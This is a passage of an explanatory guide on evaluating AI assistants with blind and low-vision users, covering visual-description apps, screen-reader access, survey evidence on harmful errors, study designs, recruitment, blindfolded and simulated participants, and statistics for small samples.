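# Evaluating AI assistants with blind and low-vision users

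## What these assistants do and why testing them with blind users is different

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use AI assistants to read print, identify objects, describe pictures and work on a computer. The term BLV covers everyone from people with no sight to people with partial sight that glasses do not correct. The assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text, and now usually images, to answer questions in ordinary language. Evaluating an assistant means finding out whether its answers are right and whether users get done what they set out to do. Sighted users can often judge both at once by comparing a description with the picture in front of them. Because blind users often cannot make that comparison, a study that collects only their opinions may miss many wrong answers.

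### The users and the screen reader

Many people who count as blind have some sight. Those with light perception, for example, can tell day from night or find a window but cannot make out shapes. Low vision covers a wider range. One person reads large print but cannot recognise a face across a table, while another sees detail in the middle of a scene and nothing at its edges. The age at which the impairment began also matters. Someone who lost their sight at fifty remembers colours and page layouts but may never have learned braille. Someone blind from birth has a lifetime's practice in working by touch and sound, but may not be helped by an instruction to press the icon shaped like a gear. For *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed only 14 users of one photo-description app, yet ten were blind and four had low vision. Ten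 of the 14 had their impairment from birth, one developed low vision at 14, and one had low vision from infancy and became totally blind in 2021.

People who cannot read a display usually operate a computer or phone through a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. JAWS and NVDA do this on Windows, VoiceOver on Apple devices and TalkBack on Android. A sighted person can see a whole page at once, but a screen reader presents only the item at the user's current position, such as a heading, a line of text or a button with its label. The user presses a key or swipes to reach the next item, or jumps from heading to heading.

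Using a screen reader changes what counts as a good answer. A sighted reader can skim four paragraphs for the one number that matters, but a screen-reader user may have to listen through them. Users may also hear an answer and then be unable to use it. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) interviewed 19 people who rely mainly on screen readers, and one said that JAWS would read out a chatbot's reply, but they could not then copy it: "I do not know where that answer is."

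### Three kinds of assistant

Visual interpretation apps describe a photo or live video and answer questions about it. Be My Eyes worked with OpenAI to introduce Be My AI, which was built on GPT-4. It was the first such app for blind users to run on a model that handles both language and images. Microsoft's Seeing AI is older, and Dey and colleagues found both apps still in use among the people they interviewed. Google offers a comparable camera app called Lookout. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in March that its app, which also connects callers to sighted volunteers by video, had passed one million blind or low-vision users.

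A single photo doesn't show how a scene changes, which is a problem when the user needs to follow the change. Six of the 14 people in the study by Xie and colleagues found Be My AI poor at describing controls that turn, such as the dial of a thermostat or a washing machine. It might recognise a thermostat but leave out the temperature. One participant gave up and called a human volunteer, who read the setting as 69, asked what she wanted, and had her keep turning until it reached 71. Another complained that "Be My AI loves to make general descriptions". That was in 2024, with a model that companies have since replaced, but the complaint has persisted. In *AI can describe a picture*, Mirchandani (2026) reported in October on a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific detail the user needed.

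With live video, an assistant no longer has to rely on a single still photo. On 1 October 2026 Google released Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live assistant for Android phones. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how it works: the user shares the camera, hears a running description, and gets spoken directions to pan right, tilt down or step back when the view is poor. Google developed it with Aira, a service whose trained staff describe scenes to blind callers, and with more than 1,000 of Aira's volunteer testers. Keverenge warns against using it for navigation, for detecting obstacles or in place of a white cane.

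Aira also works with Google on a research prototype, the Visual Interpreter in Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, which updates its description as the camera moves. The Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, reported that testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and that a human Aira agent is silently present while they use the prototype. At the time, the programme excluded outdoor navigation and web tasks. The agent's presence matters for evaluation because a sighted professional can catch errors that the tester has no way of noticing. People using a finished product at home have no one to do this.

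The camera can also be in a pair of glasses. Lindblom (2026), in *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*, reports that two organisations for blind people gave camera-equipped glasses to 20 veterans with vision loss in September 2026. Glasses leave both hands free, so results from a phone app may not apply to them.

The second kind is text chat through a screen reader. Participants in the study by Dey and colleagues used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI, none of which was made specially for blind users. The difficulty is often in the page around the conversation, where the text box may have no label, the purpose of a button may be unclear, or the copy function may not work with the screen reader. Dey and colleagues treat accessibility as a threshold, since a person who cannot find the text box cannot get an answer at all. Their participants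 also said that accessibility had improved a good deal over time. Several of these chatbots also accept photos, which overlaps with visual interpretation, so a study should record which function its participants used.

Computer-use agents, the third kind, operate programs for the user by clicking, typing and choosing menu items. For example, if a screen reader cannot read the calendar on a clinic's booking page, a blind patient could tell the agent to book the first free morning next week. This differs from a tool such as Be My Eyes Workplace, which describes what is on the screen but leaves the user to do the work. Be My Eyes presents Workplace as a complement to the screen reader. Because an agent changes things, a tester has to check the result (whether there is an appointment, and on which day) as well as the agent's report that it has finished. The patient may be unable to check the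 result, since they used the agent because their screen reader could not read the calendar.

### When the answer is all the user has

In a hypothetical case, a blind woman photographs a box of tablets and asks an app for the dose. The printed dose is one tablet twice a day, but the app answers two tablets twice a day. The printed dose is the *ground truth*, the correct answer, established independently of the assistant and used to score it. The app's answer is a *hallucination*, a statement that the image does not support. If the app had replied that the photo was too blurred to read, that would have been an *abstention*.

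Her *trust* is her belief that the app's answers are dependable, which researchers usually measure by asking her for a rating. Her *reliance* is what she does with the answer. She may take the tablets, ignore the answer or check it. *Verification* is checking the answer by another route, such as ringing the pharmacist, asking a neighbour, trying a second app or comparing it with what she remembers from the last box. If she takes two tablets, she has over-relied, whereas she would have under-relied if she had rejected a correct dose from the app.

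The woman may well give the app five stars out of five, even though its answer was wrong, because it answered her question quickly and clearly. She might give two stars to a second app that made her retake the photo four times before it read the dose correctly. Ranking the apps by satisfaction would then put them in the wrong order, and ranking them by trust might too. A diary study of a real app, VisionPal, also found a gap between users' ratings and the app's accuracy. An evaluator therefore needs separate measures. The woman is the authority on her own satisfaction and trust, but someone else has to check correctness by comparing the answer with the box, and measuring reliance requires a record of what she did with the tablets.

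Interviews by Dey and colleagues show how blind users cope with wrong answers. One participant already knew the subject and so caught an error in a measurement, though the system gave no sign of doubt. Such knowledge protects users, but they tend to lack it when they need the assistant most, such as when they ask about an unfamiliar letter. A model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, whereas a relative who misreads the letter can hesitate, or look again if asked. Many participants responded by keeping financial, medical and navigation questions for a person. Dey and colleagues point out that this policy is weak because the user must judge in advance which questions will matter.

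### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

The best numbers to start from on how often such errors do damage come from a survey of 1,735 adults that the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, ran between 1 July and 15 October 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), published in March, reports the general results. All respondents used AI at least occasionally; 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 did not, and 368 were blind or had low vision. Nineteen disability organisations helped to shape the questions, and people could answer online, by telephone or in American Sign Language. The respondents were well educated (72% had at least a bachelor's degree) and 79% were white and non-Hispanic, so they do not represent blind Americans in general.

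Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, studied respondents who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. They excluded people whose later answers showed that they did not use it, which left 622 users, 290 of them BLV. Those 290 were 79% of the BLV respondents, all of whom already used some AI. Their most common purpose was reading text (93%), followed by describing photos and scenes (78% each) and identifying details such as what is in a can (76%).

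Of the 622 users, 8% called the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. Disabled users were more favourable than nondisabled users, with 59% choosing "mostly accurate" compared with 52%. Nondisabled users were more favourable about automatic captions, and Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people detect captioning errors more easily than errors in visual descriptions. This fits the make-up of the groups, since most of the disabled people rating descriptions were BLV, while nine in ten of those rating captions could hear. But the explanation is an inference from opinions, and people who had no descriptions before may simply rate them more generously.

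The researchers also asked whether the AI had ever made a mistake that hurt the user or made life harder. Among users of visual description, 61 of 290 BLV users (21%) said yes, compared with 29 of 332 sighted users with and without other disabilities (9%). (The March report gives somewhat higher counts, from before the exclusions.) Hanuschock and Silverman offer two explanations: BLV users cannot confirm a description by looking, and some of them use it for riskier material, such as financial and medical papers. A third explanation is that BLV users have had more chances to encounter a harmful mistake, since 51% used visual description at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. The figures therefore show that harm is a common experience among BLV users, but not that a single answer is more than twice as likely to harm a BLV user as a sighted one.

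Two of the cases show how people discover errors. One respondent used an AI tool on tax forms that a screen reader could not handle, and got information that would have led to serious filing mistakes. Checking with a person revealed the problem. Another photographed a tube of skin ointment, asked for the directions, and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent knew at once that this was wrong because an ointment isn't chewed. If the answer had been to apply the ointment twice a day when the printed direction was once, it would have sounded sensible, and the respondent would probably have reported no harm.

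Checking with a person also has a drawback, because people who chose the AI to keep a bank statement private lose that privacy when they ask a neighbour to confirm the balance. In the March report, 60% of the BLV users would rather have an AI tool than a person read sensitive papers if the tool neither kept nor shared the images, but only 16% would if the images went to a technology company.

When asked how visual description could be improved, BLV users talked a great deal about the camera. One totally blind user wanted spoken directions for moving the phone left or right, and wanted the phone to turn on its own light, having heard too often that the room was too dark. Sighted users asked more for variety in the output, such as emotion and storytelling. Guided Vision now gives spoken camera directions, but it was released a year after the survey closed, so the survey's figures don't reflect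 it. Another respondent asked the makers for tutorial videos because "We didn't grow up with this AI technology". About 92% of all respondents had taught themselves by trying things out. Tutorials would have to be accessible, since inaccessible videos and training that required a mouse were among the most common barriers disabled respondents met in learning to use AI.

A survey of this kind counts only the errors that people discovered. Suppose one app misreads 20 out of 100 labels and its users discover five of the mistakes, while another misreads six and its users also discover five. The two apps would look equally good in a survey, although the first leaves 15 mistakes undetected and the second leaves one. If the makers of the first app then helped its users catch ten mistakes instead of five, reported errors would double even though the app had become safer. Someone who took a wrong dose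 and felt ill might never connect the illness with the app. The sample also excluded people who stopped using AI altogether after a bad mistake.

These omissions mostly lower the count of harmful errors, so 21% probably understates the share of BLV users whom a mistake had harmed by 2025. A questionnaire cannot show by how much. The harm figures also combine all visual description tools without separating them by model, so they cannot serve as an error rate for any product on sale in late 2026. Measuring that rate requires a sighted person to record the dose printed on the label and compare it with the app's answer, even when the answer gave the user no reason to complain.

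## Choosing the study design and the participants

No single kind of study answers every question about an AI assistant. When a blind user asks an app to read the dose on a box of tablets, a sighted person can check the answer against the box. Researchers need other methods to find out whether the user acted on the answer, whether another app would have served her better, and how many people have the same trouble. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) reviewed 506 papers from 2010 to 2019 at CHI and ASSETS, two leading conferences for this research. Among the 477 papers with a user study, 42% used interviews, 42% usability tests, 35% controlled experiments and 26% surveys. More than half combined methods.

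### Matching the design to the question

Interviews are useful when researchers don't yet know what to ask in a questionnaire. Interviewers learned about the trouble with thermostat dials by letting users of one app talk. Each interview takes perhaps an hour, and transcribing and analysing it takes several more. The usual weakness is recall bias, since people remember a bad failure from last month better than the forty unremarkable uses since. It helps to ask participants to open the app's history and go through the last five answers, but this doesn't help with errors they never noticed.

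Surveys can show how common a use or a complaint is if enough people answer. The American Foundation for the Blind needed three and a half months to collect its answers. Surveys rely on memory as much as interviews do, and no interviewer is there to ask what a respondent meant by "mostly accurate". A survey can also be the first stage of a study. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey, then tested how image quality affects AI descriptions of products.

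In an observed task session, a researcher sets a task and watches. This can show whether people finish the task and where they get stuck, but it requires staff time, travel and a correct answer prepared for every item. The tasks may also be artificial. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *I Can See Forever!*, addressed this by giving participants both fixed tasks, such as finding an item in a room or identifying a book, and tasks of their own choice, such as finding medicine bottles or crossing a street. Self-chosen tasks are closer to life, but they differ between participants, so a low score may only mean that someone chose a hard task.

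Researchers often ask people to think aloud during a session, which forces screen-reader users to talk over the screen reader. They can instead ask people to talk through the task afterwards. *Comparing Concurrent and Retrospective Verbal Protocols for Blind and Sighted Users* tried both methods with eight blind and eight sighted people who were evaluating websites. Talking afterwards revealed more problems with both groups, but it was no more efficient and participants found it more demanding.

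Sessions can take place outside a laboratory. Of the 405 papers in the 2021 review that gave a location, 34% reported sessions in participants' homes, workplaces or other familiar places, 32% in a laboratory or on campus, and 24% remotely. In *From the Lab to People's Home*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2022) used smart glasses to observe remotely what blind participants were doing at home. A home has the user's own lighting, clutter and equipment, which makes a study more realistic but makes it harder to compare participants.

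In a within-subjects comparison, each participant uses every system, so one system cannot look better just because quicker users were assigned to it. Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Audo-Sight* to compare their smart-glasses assistant with GPT-5. Eight legally blind people aged 41 to 74 went through two imagined situations, ordering food in a restaurant and catching a flight, once with each system. They did not know which system they were using, and the researchers alternated the order. However, participants could learn roughly where things were, such as the restaurant counter, the first time and use that knowledge the second time. Alternating the order shares this advantage between the systems but does not remove it. Using two matched sets of pictures would have avoided it.

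Bradshaw and colleagues used artificial tasks in that comparison to avoid the risks of real-world tests. They held the sessions online with photos taken in advance, and participants typed their questions, so nobody had to aim a camera, speak over a noisy crowd or find a gate in time. The comparison can therefore support a claim about which of two styles of answer users prefer, but it doesn't test whether the glasses would get anyone through an airport.

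Diary studies follow people through their own tasks over days or weeks. They can reveal things that a single session misses, such as the gap between ratings and accuracy that the VisionPal study found. They need technical support, regular check-ins and care with private material. The typical problem is that participants stop asking for help with tasks the assistant has failed at before. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a computer-use agent called OLLA for three weeks. After it failed at advanced formatting in Microsoft Word, some participants avoided similar requests in OneNote. Some also kept banking, passwords and personal documents away from it.

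An assistant can appear to improve when users give it fewer hard tasks. Suppose it succeeds at 80% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. In the first week, users make 50 requests of each kind, and the success rate is 50%. By the third week, they make 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and the rate is 68%, although the assistant has not changed. Researchers could detect this shift by asking participants at each check-in which tasks they considered but did not hand over, and by repeating a fixed set of tasks at the start and end of the study.

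In a replay, researchers run the requests from such a study on other models. Kodandaram and colleagues did this with four additional models, opening a fresh copy of the application for each command. Replay is useful because models change every few months, and a team can rerun the same requests when a new one appears. But it is expensive, and someone has to judge the results. Five models and 1,258 commands produced 6,290 of them, and the researchers list computing, access fees and manual checking among the reasons for not testing more models.

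Replayed requests also reflect the habits that people formed with the first model. OLLA ran on GPT-5 during the three weeks, so if users stopped asking for things that GPT-5 did badly, the remaining requests favour GPT-5 over its rivals. Replay also cannot show what users would have done next with a different assistant. A clearer first answer might have led to a different second question, and a new app's spoken camera directions might have led to a better photo.

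The table sets these designs against the questions they fit. It is a synthesis, not a published scheme.

| Research question | Design | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do people use an assistant, and how do they cope with its faults? | Interview | Hours of analysis for each person | Recall bias; silence about unnoticed errors |
| How common is a use, an opinion or a known harm? | Survey | Months of recruitment; an accessible questionnaire | Recall bias; no chance to ask what an answer meant |
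| Can people finish a given task, and where do they get stuck? | Observed task session | Staff, travel, prepared correct answers | Artificial tasks |
| Do users notice wrong answers? | Observed task session with planted errors | Safe errors and an honest explanation afterwards | Suspicion, once people find the first error |
| Do the same people do better with one system than another? | Within-subjects comparison | Longer sessions; matched sets of tasks | Practice and tiredness carried from one system to the next |
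| What happens in daily life over several weeks? | Diary study | Support, privacy safeguards, checking of results | Missing entries; avoidance of tasks that failed before |
| Would another model have handled the same requests better? | Replay | Computing, and a judgement on every result | Requests shaped by the first model; no user reaction |

### Whom to recruit

Describing a sample as "twelve blind participants" tells readers little about who took part. *User-Sensitive Mobile Interfaces* (2014) assessed 51 people who had light perception at most, over about a year. Each person attended two 45-minute sessions, which covered background, touch and cognitive abilities, and then performance with ordinary mobile devices. The researchers could recruit for variety in age, education and occupation, but they had to test people to learn how sensitive their touch was. Few teams evaluating an AI assistant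 can prepare this thoroughly, but they can at least record the participant characteristics that are likely to change the result.

The first things to consider when choosing participants are the degree and onset of their vision loss. Nine of the ten people who tested *SceneScout* (2025), a system that describes street-view pictures, were totally blind. The tenth had low vision, with severe distortion in the centre of the visual field, and used no mobility aid. One such participant can make useful comments but cannot represent low-vision users in general. *Spatial navigation with horizontally spatialized sounds in early and late blind individuals* compared 12 early-blind people with 11 who had lost their sight at 16 or older. The researchers also calculated an index of how long each late-blind person had been blind, because someone who lost their sight at 20 has had far more practice at 70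 than at 25.

Participants' training also affects the help they need, especially with directions. Orientation and mobility (O&M) training teaches people to know where they are and travel safely without sight. "The door is at two o'clock" may be enough for someone who has had this training, while someone who recently lost their sight may need each step described. Researchers should ask participants about their O&M training as well as whether they use a cane or a guide dog.

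Language can change the result even when the tasks stay the same. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese app Zhipu succeeded at 73% of tasks in Chinese but 55% in English, and it sometimes answered English questions in Chinese. Participants' other disabilities deserve the same attention, because an assistant that speaks its answers may fail someone with poor hearing, and one that needs a steady photo may fail someone with a tremor. Researchers often exclude people with other disabilities so that these don't affect the comparison. None of the 12 participants in *Wheeler* (2024), a study of a three-wheeled input device, had a motor impairment. That is reasonable for a first test, but it limits the findings to users with full use of their hands.

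Participants tend to be both young and technically experienced. The *Wheeler* participants were 22 to 39 years old, most were students, and all knew a Windows screen reader. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of guidance for screen-reader users in unfamiliar software, had 12 blind participants aged 21 to 44. The researchers sensibly chose people who did not know the software well, but all 12 had used tools such as ChatGPT before, and only one had little experience with them. Sight loss becomes more common with age, so a study with nobody over 44 leaves out a large share of the people an assistant might help.

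Eligibility rules can unintentionally exclude beginners. Kodandaram and colleagues required participants to use a screen reader regularly, have everyday experience with desktop programs, and know common applications well enough to manage for three weeks. Two of the eight participants still rated their expertise as "beginner", but someone who had never learned to use Word could not take part. The rule made the study feasible, but it excluded the people whom an agent that operates Word might help most.

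Studies that recruit only experienced users can overstate how well an app works, because many of the people who struggled with it have already stopped using it. Suppose 100 people install an app and 40 give up within a month because they cannot aim the camera or find the right button. Those 40 would succeed at 30% of a set of tasks, and the 60 who stay would succeed at 80%. A study limited to people with three months' experience would find a success rate of about 80%, but the rate for everyone who tried the app is 60%. Researchers can avoid confusing the two figures by also recruiting a group of newcomers and reporting their results separately.

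### Finding participants and paying them

Researchers rely heavily on blindness organisations to recruit participants. These organisations lend credibility to a request and already know how to reach their members accessibly. However, they reach people who belong to an organisation or use its services, and those people may have had more training than someone who lost their sight at 75 and has never contacted one. The *Wheeler* study recruited through a service institution and got mostly students. *VizAbility* (2023), a test of a system that answers questions about charts, recruited six people aged from 25 to over 65 through another organisation. The researchers had tried to vary expertise, but all six were at least intermediate screen-reader users.

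Other recruitment routes have gaps too. The eight OLLA participants came from a list of people who had taken part in earlier accessibility studies, and from those people's acquaintances. The researchers contacted each person by their preferred method, such as email or telephone. Such a list saves months, but it fills up with experienced participants who know what researchers want to hear about. Zhang and colleagues recruited through social media, which misses people who don't use it. Recruiting through eye clinics, rehabilitation services and older people's groups could fill some of the gaps, if the study allows people to join by telephone.

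Published payments vary widely. Zhang and colleagues paid 15 dollars an hour. The 12 people in *From Struggle to Success* received 30 dollars each, and the ten *SceneScout* participants received 12-dollar meal vouchers. The OLLA participants received 100 dollars for three weeks in which the researchers encouraged at least ten commands a day. Participants issued an average of 157 commands each, so they earned about 64 cents a command, without counting installation, check-ins and a final interview. Low pay for long work favours enthusiasts and people with free time. A fair budget covers travel, time spent on accessible set-up and screening, and payment for people who stop early.

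Some participants will stop early or miss part of the study, so it helps to recruit more people than the analysis needs. In the study of early- and late-blind people, three of the 12 early-blind participants never did the navigation task, and three of the 11 late-blind participants never did the detection task.

### Blindfolded testers

Because of these difficulties, some teams test on blindfolded sighted people. Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024), in *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research*, examined 100 papers from 2017 to 2022 that presented AI technology for people with visual impairments. Only 27 included a study with human participants, and only 16 had at least one participant with sight loss. The specialist conferences have a better record. In the 2021 review, 90% of papers with a user study had disabled or older participants.

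A study's total number of participants can hide how few of them are blind or low-vision. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) lists the participants in recent studies. One study had 394, of whom 347 were sighted, 40 were blind or low-vision and seven were professional describers. Three other studies on the list relied on one, two and five accessibility experts. A reader should look for the number of blind and low-vision participants and ignore the total.

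Zhang and colleagues' main results on video assistants come from three people wearing blindfolds, who tried three systems on tasks such as climbing stairs, finding a cane and boarding a vehicle. GPT-4o succeeded at 93% of tasks in English and 94% in Chinese, ahead of Zhipu and an open model called VITA-1.5. These models are now old, but the more lasting problem is that none of the figures came from blind participants.

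The same researchers then ran a small user study of Zhipu with five visually impaired people and three blindfolded ones. On the fixed tasks, the blindfolded users all succeeded every time, while the visually impaired users had success rates of 60%, 75%, 80%, 80% and 100%. On self-chosen tasks, the blindfolded group averaged 93% and the visually impaired group 75%. Satisfaction was similar, at 7.7 and 7.4 out of ten. The groups are tiny and badly matched, since the blindfolded users were 22 to 24 years old and one of the blind users was 90. Still, a study of only the blindfolded users would have reported a perfect score on the fixed tasks.

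Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *Can blindfolded users replace blind ones in product testing?*. They tested glasses that display artificial eyes, so that a blind wearer can appear to make eye contact. Twenty blind and 20 blindfolded students each held ten-minute conversations with a sighted partner and then rated the communication on a seven-point scale. The blindfolded students gave an average rating of 6.3 for how well they and their partner understood each other's messages, compared with 4.7 from the blind students. The blindfolded students also gave higher ratings for awareness of the partner and understanding of the partner's emotions.

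Everyone in the two groups wore an opaque mask, so differences in remaining sight cannot explain the gap, but other differences might. The blind participants came from a special education school in one city, and the blindfolded ones were university students in another. The average age was about 17 in the blind-sighted pairs and 23 in the blindfolded-sighted pairs. The researchers adjusted for age, but no adjustment can separate the effect of blindness from the effects of school and city when each group comes from a different place. The result is a strong reason not to substitute one group for the other, but weaker evidence that blindness itself lowers the ratings.

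Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Qiu and colleagues describe a navigation test by Zeng and Weber in which five blind people clearly outperformed five blindfolded people because of their orientation and mobility skills. They also describe Kamel and Landay's test of an audio drawing interface, which found no significant difference between two groups of eight, but they note that 16 people may have been too few to reveal one.

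An experiment on walking past obstacles helps to explain the disagreement. In *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention*, sighted participants guided only by sound detected the obstacle on 75% of trials, while blind participants with no special training in echolocation detected it on 96%. With a sensory substitution device, which conveys the surroundings through another sense, both groups detected it every time and avoided collisions at similar rates (93% for the sighted group and 90% for the blind group). Blindfolded sighted people were therefore a fair substitute for blind people when the device did the detecting, but a poor one when success depended on the person's own skill. By the same reasoning, participants' vision matters a great deal if they have to photograph a medicine box for an app, but little if they only submit a finished photo.

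Testing with blindfolded sighted people can also hide a difference between two versions of a product. *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions* compared guided walking along a path with unguided walking towards sounds. Only the blind participants performed better when guided. Designers who tested only sighted people might have concluded that guidance made no difference and left it out.

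The opinions of blindfolded sighted testers are even less transferable to blind users. Medical Xpress (2015) reported on research by the psychologist Arielle Silverman, who is blind, in which people who had just had their eyes covered judged blind people less capable of work and independent living than other participants did. They had experienced only the first few minutes of not seeing, without the years of learning that follow. The National Federation of the Blind's *If you want to help the blind, blindfolding yourself isn't the answer* makes the same complaint, based on the experience of a writer who was born blind and whose school friends used to borrow the writer's cane and walk around with their eyes shut. A tester who believes that blindness makes people helpless may well praise any device that helps at all.

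Sighted people can still contribute to some evaluations. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), sighted people rated descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles, first without seeing the picture and then with it. Their ratings correlated with those of BLV participants on every question, so sighted raters can help filter out bad descriptions. However, the two groups may still disagree on whether a description is good enough, because a correlation shows only that they rank descriptions in a similar order.

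Testing with blindfolded sighted people is easiest to justify as an early safety check. *Outdoor Navigation Assistive System Based on Robust and Real-Time Visual–Auditory Substitution Approach* first tested its sound-based navigation aid with one blindfolded person on a university campus, with a sighted guide alongside to prevent accidents and help at road crossings. Such a test can show that the aid freezes, lags or sends someone towards a kerb before blind volunteers have to rely on it. Blind people should then repeat the safety test, because they walk faster, use canes and dogs, and listen to traffic while the aid is making its own sounds. Success with a blindfolded person is not evidence that the aid is useful, because that person has no cane technique, has probably seen the campus, and doesn't need the aid in daily life.

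### Simulated participants

A newer kind of stand-in for participants is a persona, a language model given an instruction such as "You have low vision". In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested whether personas predict what real people can do. Chen used other researchers' measurements of the eyesight and reading of 56 people with low vision. For each person, Chen gave a model their letter-chart score, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis, then asked it to copy sentences, each with a stated print size, and stop where that person would stop.

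Chen compared the personas with a simple rule, which assumes that people can read sentences down to the size of the smallest letters they can identify on the chart. The rule was wrong by about one and a half chart lines on average, and no persona did better. The models mostly repeated the letter-chart score they had been given. This fails for people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, because they may recognise a single letter but be unable to read a sentence of the same size. The models predicted that these readers could manage smaller print than they could, even though the instruction included the diagnosis.

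In another of Chen's tests, 14 models received a clear photo and a persona with extremely poor eyesight. They still named the object correctly 84% to 98% of the time, while people who saw photos blurred to match that eyesight could only guess. A simulated user that receives the picture can therefore check the assistant's description against it, which a blind user cannot do. Such a simulation would greatly overestimate how many wrong answers users notice.

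Chen's models included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so weak models do not explain the problem. Earlier work had similar trouble. *Not There Yet* (Natalie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 40 low-vision participants with GPT-4o. Chen reports that describing each person's vision brought the model no closer to that person's answers than a minimal instruction did. Adding one real answer from the person raised agreement from 0.59 to 0.70. Richer personas than Chen's short ones might do better, but the useful information in *Not There Yet* came from a real participant.

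Simulated people also differ too little from one another. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which simulated tests of where people click on a screen, the models' answers were too accurate and varied too little. An evaluation needs both people who misunderstand a button and people who find it at once.

Simulated participants are better used for rehearsal. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 people tried out interview questions on simulated participants and found gaps in their plans. But the answers were suspiciously complete, and one user "hardly wanted to insert any follow-up questions". Real interviewees can be brief, cautious or vague. An interviewer who has practised only on a model may be unprepared for someone who says only that the app is "fine".

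### What 8 to 20 participants can show

Most studies with blind people are small. Across 208 papers in the 2021 review, the median number of BLV participants was 13. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), a 12-participant study of talking 3D models, gives 6 to 12 as a common range and attributes it to the low incidence of blindness and the difficulty of recruiting.

Groups of eight to 20 participants are good at finding problems. If a fault affects three users in ten, the chance that at least one of eight participants encounters it is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. For a fault that affects one user in ten, the chance is 57% with eight participants and 88% with 20. Finding no problem is much less informative. If none of eight participants has an accident with an app, up to 31% of users might still have one, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 20 does, the limit is 14%.

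Percentages from small groups are imprecise. If five people out of eight finish a task, the success rate is 63%, but the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 86%. For 12 out of 20, the interval is roughly 39% to 78%. Reporting "five of eight" is more honest than "63%" because the reader can see how few people there were.

Percentages can also make it unclear what the researchers counted. In the *Audo-Sight* comparison, 62% preferred the new system, 15% preferred GPT-5 and 23% found them comparable. The paper's opening summary presents the 62% as a share of participants, but there were eight participants, and no number of people out of eight makes 15%. The results section refers to responses, and the three figures would fit eight, two and three responses out of 13. If so, some people answered more than once, and the 13 responses provide less information than responses from 13 different people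 would.

Small groups are better suited to comparing two systems when each participant uses both, provided the difference is large and consistent. If all eight participants do better with one app, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If seven of the eight do, the figure is 7%, so the result is only suggestive.

### Many answers from a few people

Diary studies seem to escape the problem of small samples because each person supplies so many results. The OLLA study collected 1,258 commands, and with GPT-5 the agent completed 52.5% of them. Treating every command as independent gives a margin of error of

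1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 1,258) = 0.028,

or about 3 percentage points either way. Kodandaram and colleagues report almost exactly this interval, from 49.8% to 55.3%.

The commands are not independent, however, because the same eight people issued them all. Someone who phrases requests clearly and works mainly in Word will succeed more often than someone who struggles with large spreadsheets. Once a study has 100 commands from one person, another from the same person adds little information about blind users in general. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it by the within-person correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same person are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails.

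The loss of information is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of results per person. Here m is 1,258 / 8, or about 157. Assume for illustration that ρ is 0.05, which sounds negligible and means that people's underlying success rates typically differ from the average by about 11 points. The design effect is then 1 + 156 × 0.05, or about 8.8. Dividing 1,258 by 8.8 gives an effective sample of about 143 independent commands, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 8. The success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 61%.

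Even that margin is slightly too narrow, because the multiplier 1.96 is too small for only eight people. A more cautious multiplier widens the margin to about 10 points. The margin also depends on the assumed correlation, ρ. It would be about 4 points if ρ were 0.01 and 11 if ρ were 0.10. A team that has the data should estimate ρ from each participant's success rate. Publishing those eight rates would let readers see the spread.

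The formula implies that money for more data is usually better spent on more participants than on a longer study. With ρ at 0.05, extending the diary from three weeks to six would double the commands but raise the effective sample only from 143 to 151. However long the study lasts, eight people can't provide the equivalent of more than 8 / 0.05, or 160, independent commands. Recruiting 16 people for three weeks would double the effective sample to about 285 and cut the margin from 8 points to 6.

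Researchers can analyze the results with a *mixed-effects model*. It estimates the effect of interest, such as the difference between two assistants, while allowing each participant to have a higher or lower starting level. It can do the same for tasks, which matters here because the 1,258 commands contained 304 distinct requests, many of them repeated with different wording or numbers. The model uses all the data, even when the number of commands varies from person to person. It cannot make up for having only eight participants, so its estimate of how much users differ will be rough.

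A small qualitative sample is right when researchers want to learn what can go wrong or why people behave as they do. For example, they have to discover that users misjudge descriptions of dials before they can count how often it happens. Small samples also suit studies of a new device with only three copies, or of a rare group such as deafblind braille readers. Researchers should then choose participants who differ from one another, including a newcomer, an expert, someone with low vision and someone who has given up on AI assistants. They can stop recruiting when further interviews reveal nothing new, and report the kinds of problem they found without converting them to percentages.

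## Preparing tasks, equipment and questionnaires that work without sight

A task can fail because the model gave a wrong answer, the participant's photo left out the label, the screen reader could not reach a button, or the questionnaire made no sense when read aloud. Researchers can tell these causes apart afterwards only if they prepared for them.

### Choosing tasks from real requests

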